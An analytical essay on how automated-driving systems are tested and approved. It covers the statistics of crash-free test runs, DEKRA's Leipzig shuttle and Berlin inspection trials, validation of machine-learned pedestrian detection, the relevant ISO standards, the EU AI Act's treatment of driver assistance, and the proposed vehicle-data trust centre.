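After 60 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be almost one in twenty. Dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit for the rate.

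| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound holds only for this scenario, these speeds, this van and the software version on the car that day. The version matters because manufacturers now update software after sale, which is one reason DEKRA has proposed a data trust centre. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but 60 runs in one afternoon with the same dummy under the same sky are not. If the perception software handles that scene correctly once, it will probably do so 60 times, so the last 59 runs add very little evidence.

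Burckhardt's millions of kilometres follow from the same arithmetic. A vehicle would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less than once in 10 million kilometres.

A test engineer could fairly reply that track tests are meant to check a model or a safety argument, not to estimate crash rates. If the simulation predicts that the car will stop with two metres to spare and it stops with only half a metre on the track, one run is enough to expose a serious error. On this view, 60 different cut-ins, each with a prediction written down beforehand, would be a much harder test of the model than one cut-in repeated 60 times. A few repeats are still worthwhile because they show how much the braking point varies from run to run.

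The reply seems right to me about what the track is good for, but it makes the safety case depend on the simulation. Agreement at sixty points supports the 4,000 simulated results only if the simulation is also accurate between those points. That is a reasonable assumption for braking and steering, which follow well-understood physics, but a much shakier one for perception, where a small change in how an object looks can change the result. The missing figures on DEKRA's simulation therefore matter more than the number of track runs it can do.

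### The Leipzig shuttles

DEKRA's best-documented road case is Absolut, a publicly funded project to run automated minibuses in the north of Leipzig. The route was about seven kilometres long, with twelve traffic lights, and connected the suburban railway station at the trade fair with the BMW plant. Absolut aimed for speeds of up to 70 km/h in ordinary traffic. According to a PwC study that Geiger cites, most of the roughly 40 German shuttle projects at the time ran for one or two kilometres at up to 20 km/h.

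Geiger describes the vehicles as two shuttles from the French maker EasyMile. The university institute that worked on them, the Institut für Leichtbau und Kunststofftechnik, lists one EasyMile EZ10 and one Volkswagen eCrafter, an electric van, in its *Research Report 2021* (2021). The institute is probably right, since the vehicle that later carried passengers was the Volkswagen.

DEKRA prepared a risk analysis of the route and a safety assessment of the vehicle with the project partners, but it has not published details of either. The risk analysis presumably identifies places along the seven kilometres where the shuttle could get into difficulty, such as a junction with a poor view. The safety assessment would cover whether the van was still safe after engineers had connected a computer to its steering and brakes. Unlike a swarm test, both concern one vehicle on one road, so their conclusions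 don't carry over to another route.

Saxony's State Office for Road Construction and Transport, not DEKRA, issued the van's trial permit. TU Dresden's *Automated driving in Leipzig* (2022) reports that the office did so after the van's conversion was complete in September 2021, and that "approval by DEKRA" followed in January 2022. The engineering company IAV helped convert the van, and its *Absolutely passenger-friendly* (2022) mentions "official DEKRA approval" for speeds up to 50 km/h. Both phrases probably refer to a positive assessment that the project needed before it could start.

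The van first drove automatically on public roads in early 2022. In October, 50 employees of the companies involved began a four-week trial in which they could order it by app. Urban Transport Magazine reported that the van ran from Tuesday to Thursday between 1 and 5 pm, at no more than 50 km/h, and that higher speeds would be possible only at a later stage of development. A safety driver was always on board, and a control centre monitored the van remotely.

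That timetable adds up to 48 hours. Even if the van had driven at 50 km/h without stopping, it would have covered only 2,400 kilometres. By the rule of three, a crash-free trial of that length can only rule out a crash rate above one in 800 kilometres. Because a safety driver was ready to step in, the trial shows even less about the automation. The number of times the driver intervened would be more informative, but neither IAV nor TU Dresden gives it.

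In a council paper of May 2023, the city of Leipzig said the project had demonstrated the vehicle technology for speeds up to 50 km/h (Stadt Leipzig, 2023). The van's insurance covered automated driving up to 70 km/h, but the city does not claim that the project had proved the system at that speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it nearly doubles between 50 and 70 km/h.

The paper also describes the safety driver as the fallback that kept additional risks out of the permit and the operation. Absolut therefore showed that an automated van could carry passengers on a real route under supervision, but not that it could do so alone, and nobody involved seems to have claimed otherwise.

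A second project, Absolut II, aimed to replace the safety driver. It began in autumn 2023 and was due to end in September 2026. A supervisor in a control centre would help when the shuttle got stuck, for example by allowing it to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. TU Dresden's *Mobility of the future* lists ten partners, and DEKRA is not among them, although it wasn't a formal partner in the first project either. TU Dresden's *ABSOLUT II reaches the next milestone* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the partners had connected many of the components but had not yet tested the complete system.

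Leipzig's transport company has since moved towards vehicles from industrial manufacturers. Silicon Saxony (2026) reported that a project started in March 2026 is to bring one such vehicle, a Level 4 shuttle, to the city, with results due by mid-2028. The company also coordinates a national project with 30 partners to connect automated vehicles of different makes to existing control centres. dpa-AFX's *Projekt zum autonomen Fahren wird aus Leipzig koordiniert* (2026) names Leipzig as one of the national project's five test areas.

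### The Berlin test drive

In June 2026 TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV testing companies, tried out a different kind of road test. German law requires a separate approval for the area in which a Level 4 vehicle will operate, and an inspector may check the vehicle on a real drive there. An earlier rehearsal of the approval process, which included the KBA, left out the drive because there was no vehicle. The TÜV-Verband project paper describes how the association planned to include it, using a fictitious application for an area in Berlin and a research car called Edgar from the Technical University of Munich.

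The test car, Edgar, drove from the Federal Ministry of Transport to the Radialsystem, an events venue, while the inspectors tried the new method. All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* (2026) calls it the first such trial. Tarantas News' *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam* reports that the inspectors tentatively concluded that the method works, but that the car still lacked part of what it needs for full Level 4 clearance.

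In Leipzig, DEKRA assessed a specific van for use on the road, whereas the Berlin drive mainly tested the inspection itself. On such a drive, inspectors can watch how a car deals with real streets and people, which tests with dummies at the Lausitzring can't show. But one trip across a city is a very small sample, and an inspector who sees the car handle a junction well still can't tell how close the car came to misinterpreting it.

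## How DEKRA says machine-learned perception should be validated

An engineer can specify, for example, that a brake must stop a car from 80 km/h within 40 metres, and then measure whether it does. Nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like that way, because people push prams, sit in wheelchairs, carry ladders and stand half hidden behind vans. Developers instead train a neural network on a very large number of labelled images, adjusting its internal values until its outputs match the labels. No engineer wrote the resulting criteria, and nobody can simply read and check them.

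In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and its developers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was more than 100 metres away when it first detected her. Braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it in little over 30 metres, so better brakes would not have helped.

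A network also depends on its training images. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that the detectors missed a clearly larger share of children than of adults. These were research models, so the result does not carry over directly to production cars, but an average score can hide this kind of weakness in any detector. For example, if 200 of the 100,000 pedestrians in a test set are pushing bicycles, a network that misses half of those 200 and finds everyone else still scores 99.9%.

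A larger test set helps only if it adds the kinds of people it has too few of. This set has only 200 people pushing bicycles, but as with repeated track runs, it takes 299 successes in a row to show a failure rate below 1%. If the developer collected the training and test images on the same streets, both sets probably lack the same cases. Unfamiliar objects are a bigger problem, because a network may ignore an overturned trailer or label it as something else with high confidence.

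### What DEKRA asks for

Xavier Valero, DEKRA's director of AI and advanced analytics, warned in the company's *AI in vehicles* (2025) that such failures "can never be ruled out". He wants strict oversight and validation, plus quality management over the AI's whole life cycle, so that all activities remain "traceable and verifiable". If a network failed to detect a pedestrian, an investigator could then find out which version was running, what its developers had trained it on and who had released it.

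A month later DEKRA's chief executive, Stan Zurkiewicz, told an AI summit in Paris that "traditional one-time validation methods are no longer sufficient", according to DEKRA (2025). He asked for continuous evaluation, including after updates and when operating conditions change. He said classical safety engineering also needs model interpretability, strong data governance and continuous performance monitoring.

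Interpretability methods are meant to show what a network's answer depends on. They might reveal that a detector relies on the stripes of a zebra crossing, which would be a good reason to test it where there are no stripes. But they don't give a failure rate, and a plausible explanation of the network's answers on 50 images doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next one.

Data governance is more directly useful to an outside tester. It should show where the images came from, who labelled them and whether any test images were also used in training, which would inflate the test score.

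Monitoring can find situations missing from the test set, but only if the error is detected. If the radar detects an object and the camera network doesn't, the car can record the mismatch. If every sensor misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb in time, the log may contain no record of the error.

Zurkiewicz also spoke of AI components that "continuously learn and adapt", but in most cars the network stays fixed until the manufacturer sends a new version. These updates, and changes on the street such as the arrival of electric scooters, are stronger reasons for continuous evaluation than learning during use.

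DEKRA has said little about vehicle AI in its more recent American announcements. None of the headlines of the 12 items at the top of DEKRA's *Press Releases*, dated July to November 2026, concerns AI in vehicles. Two of the items are about Keysight Technologies and ProcessUnity receiving certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages AI. This certification covers an organisation's rules and responsibilities, and does not show that a detector it trains works well.

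### How the three ISO standards divide the work

DEKRA refers to three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Two are familiar from Regulation 157: ISO 26262, on malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448, on hazards without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. All three could apply to the same missed pedestrian, depending on the cause:

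| Why the car misses the pedestrian | Main document | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault corrupts the network's stored values | ISO 26262 | Detect the fault and switch to a backup |
| Low sun washes out the image, though the camera works as designed | ISO 21448 | Add another sensor or restrict when the system may operate |
| The training images contained too few people pushing bicycles | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 | Collect more images, retrain and test on separate data |

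The last two rows overlap because a gap in the training data is also a hazard that arises without a malfunction. ISO 21448 calls for developers to look for such hazards and reduce them, and ISO/PAS 8800 deals with how to do that for machine-learned components. DEKRA describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering the AI from design to deployment, with an emphasis on data quality, validation and monitoring in operation.

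DEKRA calls the same document the foundation for "vehicle software lifecycle management" on its undated event page, *How AI is Powering the Future of Automated Driving*. That is too broad, because cars contain plenty of software without AI. The page also names ISO 5083, which covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole.

DEKRA sells training, assessment and certification for ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. A certificate can show that a developer worked in an orderly way and argued its case properly. But none of the three documents sets a minimum detection rate for pedestrians, so the developer and the assessor have to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

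The German car industry association VDA also argues, in its *Stellungnahme zur Klassifizierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2026), that authorities should accept work done under these standards as proof, without a separate AI procedure. It adds that Level 2 systems are further protected because a human can correct them and conventionally programmed functions limit what they can do.

Such a limit could cap how sharply the network may steer, and an assessor can check it much like any other software. The limit makes a wrong action less dangerous, but a cap on steering or braking can't make the car brake for a pedestrian it hasn't detected, and at Level 3 there may be no driver watching who could brake instead.

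### What a published test method would contain

Zurkiewicz's summit announcement lists "AI model validation" among DEKRA's services. Neither he nor Valero names a metric, a dataset or a pass mark, so a manufacturer's customers cannot tell from their statements what a model has to achieve to pass.

The choice of metric alone can change whether a network passes. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second, a pedestrian is in view for ten seconds and the network misses 30 of the 300 images. The detection rate is 90% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. The car can bridge scattered gaps using the images before and after each one, but if the misses are consecutive, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

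A usable requirement would have to be something like "detect 99.9% of pedestrians between 10 and 80 metres away within 0.3 seconds of their coming into view", with separate results for children, darkness and rain. (The numbers are illustrative.) It would also need a rule for a model that passes overall but fails for children in the rain.

DEKRA would have good reason to keep the test images secret, since developers could otherwise train on them. Customers may also insist that their results stay confidential. But a tester could publish the metrics, categories and pass marks without revealing the images or any customer's results.

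DEKRA's event page lists Sergio Frauca, who manages its AI services for outside customers, as a national expert on the European standards committee for AI. His committee work includes a group on testing AI-based systems, and he has also taken part in an international standards group on safety and AI. This is evidence of expertise, but an outsider can't learn from it how DEKRA tests a particular network.

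### Whether the AI Act makes driver assistance high-risk

In its October 2025 text, DEKRA says the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies driver assistance systems as high-risk because a malfunction could endanger people. This description of the classification is partly right, but it is misleading about the consequences.

AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give lane assistance as an example of a possible safety component, because it could cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly, even though a carmaker may intend it to make driving more pleasant.

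The EU narrowed the definition in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. Even so, a manufacturer probably couldn't escape the high-risk class by calling lane assistance a comfort feature, because a component also counts if its failure endangers health, safety or property. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this half of the definition remains.

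The other condition is less settled. VDA points out that the draft guidelines explain third-party assessment using the procedures for products such as machinery, and don't specify whether vehicle type approval counts. It probably does, because an authority must approve the vehicle before sale and the draft also accepts "equivalent mechanisms". VDA has still asked for an explicit example, and it objects to the draft's lane assistance example because type approval already examines that risk.

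Even if a system is high-risk, most of the Act's requirements don't apply to it directly. The vehicle laws, including Regulation 2018/858 on type approval, are in Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. These include the classification rule and the articles that amend the sectoral laws, but not the detailed duties on risk management, data and accuracy that apply to Section A products such as lifts.

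Those duties can also reach cars through new type-approval rules. Article 107, which DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces, requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes such rules for AI safety components. This leaves the Commission considerable freedom over how much of those requirements to include, and until it acts, manufacturers have to satisfy the existing type-approval rules.

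DEKRA's text mentions an exception for type approval and calls driver assistance "indirectly regulated". But it presents the exception as depending on whether a system has already gone through an assessment, when Article 2(2) applies to the whole product category. Valero states that providers must meet the Act's requirements and also set up a comprehensive AI management system. This is sound advice to a carmaker, but it overstates what the Act itself requires for vehicles.

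Other organisations in the field are also unclear on this point. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by ERTICO, a mobility association to which DEKRA belongs, gives August 2028 as the date when high-risk obligations take effect for vehicle safety components. This seems inconsistent with Article 2(2), under which most of those obligations never apply to vehicles directly.

The July 2026 amendment also added Article 60a, which lets EU countries allow real-world tests, including road trials, of high-risk AI in Section B products to check it against the Act's detailed requirements. The developer and the competent authority must first agree on a test plan. Each country decides whether to allow these tests, so a new market for testing companies is possible but not guaranteed.

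DEKRA has a stake in how machine-learned perception is validated. According to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), DEKRA wants testing companies to help assess high-risk products as independent third parties. It also wants AI in automated driving to be classified as safety-relevant in a binding way, which suggests that it doesn't think the law has fully settled the matter. DEKRA reported spending just over 900,000 euros on lobbying in Germany in 2025, across all subjects.

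The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited DEKRA under the AI Act, but for biometric systems rather than vehicle perception. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported in March 2026 that the accreditation covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by physical or behavioural traits. Recognising whose face is in an image is a different task from detecting a person in the road. DEKRA calls itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act, which may well be true.

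### When an update changes the car

Type approval applies to a vehicle with particular software, and manufacturers now change that software over the air. In a 2021 interview with Geiger, Joachim Klink of the IT company T-Systems said Tesla had rolled out more than 150 updates in 2020. By T-Systems' analysis, about 30% of them could affect driving safety. That is about one every eight days, although a single car may not have received them all.

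UN Regulation 156, for which the KBA appointed DEKRA in 2021, covers how manufacturers manage updates. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, says type approval makes the regulation effectively binding and that it requires documented management systems, auditability and end-to-end evidence. The manufacturer must determine whether an update affects an approved system and, if it does, go back to the authority.

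This works reasonably well when a programmer changes one line and can say what depends on it. The effects of retraining a network are harder to judge. If developers add 10,000 images of overturned trailers, the new version may recognise trailers better but children slightly worse, because training can alter values used to recognise both. The manufacturer has to rerun the old tests as well as the new ones to detect this. An audit of its update process can check that it does so, but does not by itself give an outsider a measurement of the new network.

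Klink agreed that a new type-approval test after every update would be impractical. He proposed that an independent third party such as DEKRA should have direct access to the code for checks, either at random or when there is a particular reason. T-Systems had been helping DEKRA develop the idea since the beginning of 2020. The main element is a "trust centre", a body that would give testing organisations access to data relevant to safety and the environment. DEKRA's *Controlled access to vehicle data* describes it as independent and acting on behalf of the state.

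### For and against the trust centre

The best argument for independent access to data is that a manufacturer shouldn't be the only one to decide which data count as evidence against its own product. If cars in a fleet brake for no reason 500 times and the manufacturer files 480 of these events under "driver comfort", an inspector who receives only the safety file sees 20. In a statement published by DEKRA, its then chief executive, Kölbl, called access to "unmodified and non-prefiltered data" vital for checking driver assistance and automated driving.

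DEKRA also argues that an inspection every two years will no longer be enough when a software update can change a car overnight. With a trust centre, inspectors could see which software version a car is running and whether faults became more common after an update.

A network's behaviour depends on millions of stored numbers, and an inspector can't tell from reading them whether it will recognise a child in the rain. To find out, the inspector would have to run the network on a separate set of test images, which requires a working copy of the model and a lot of computing power. Klink's proposal for access to code would partly meet these requirements, but access to a car's fault records alone would not.

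Carmakers object mainly on security grounds. VDA (2024) asked the European Commission to support its own data-access concept, ADAXO, arguing that it would help protect vehicles' functional safety and cyber security as well as the data. Klink answers that the trust centre would be read-only, so nobody could use it to manipulate a vehicle's data. This does not address data theft, and a body with access to data from millions of cars would be an attractive target. Klink also said it would need strict rules on who may see what and when.

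Privacy is a similar problem because vehicle data can reveal where people go. CITA (2021), the international association of vehicle inspection organisations, supports a trust centre and wants the vehicle's user or owner to keep control of the data. In the statement, Kölbl also called for the user's consent, except for official tasks. That exception could be large if routine inspection counts as an official task.

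Trade secrets are probably a bigger obstacle for a perception model than for a fault code. A trained network represents years of work, and a testing company that also serves competitors would have to convince the manufacturer that nothing will leak. Testing the model on the manufacturer's premises, with images the tester brings, would reduce the risk. Somebody would also have to pay for common interfaces, secure storage and staff who can evaluate a network. Klink gave no estimate of the cost.

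DEKRA would benefit commercially from most versions of the plan. It wants inspections "as and when needed" instead of only every two years, which could mean more of them, and access to data would let it sell or carry out checks that only the manufacturer can do today. CITA's support is not independent confirmation, because DEKRA is a member. These interests don't make the argument about filtered data wrong, but it only supports letting someone other than the manufacturer see the data, and that could equally be the KBA or a public laboratory.
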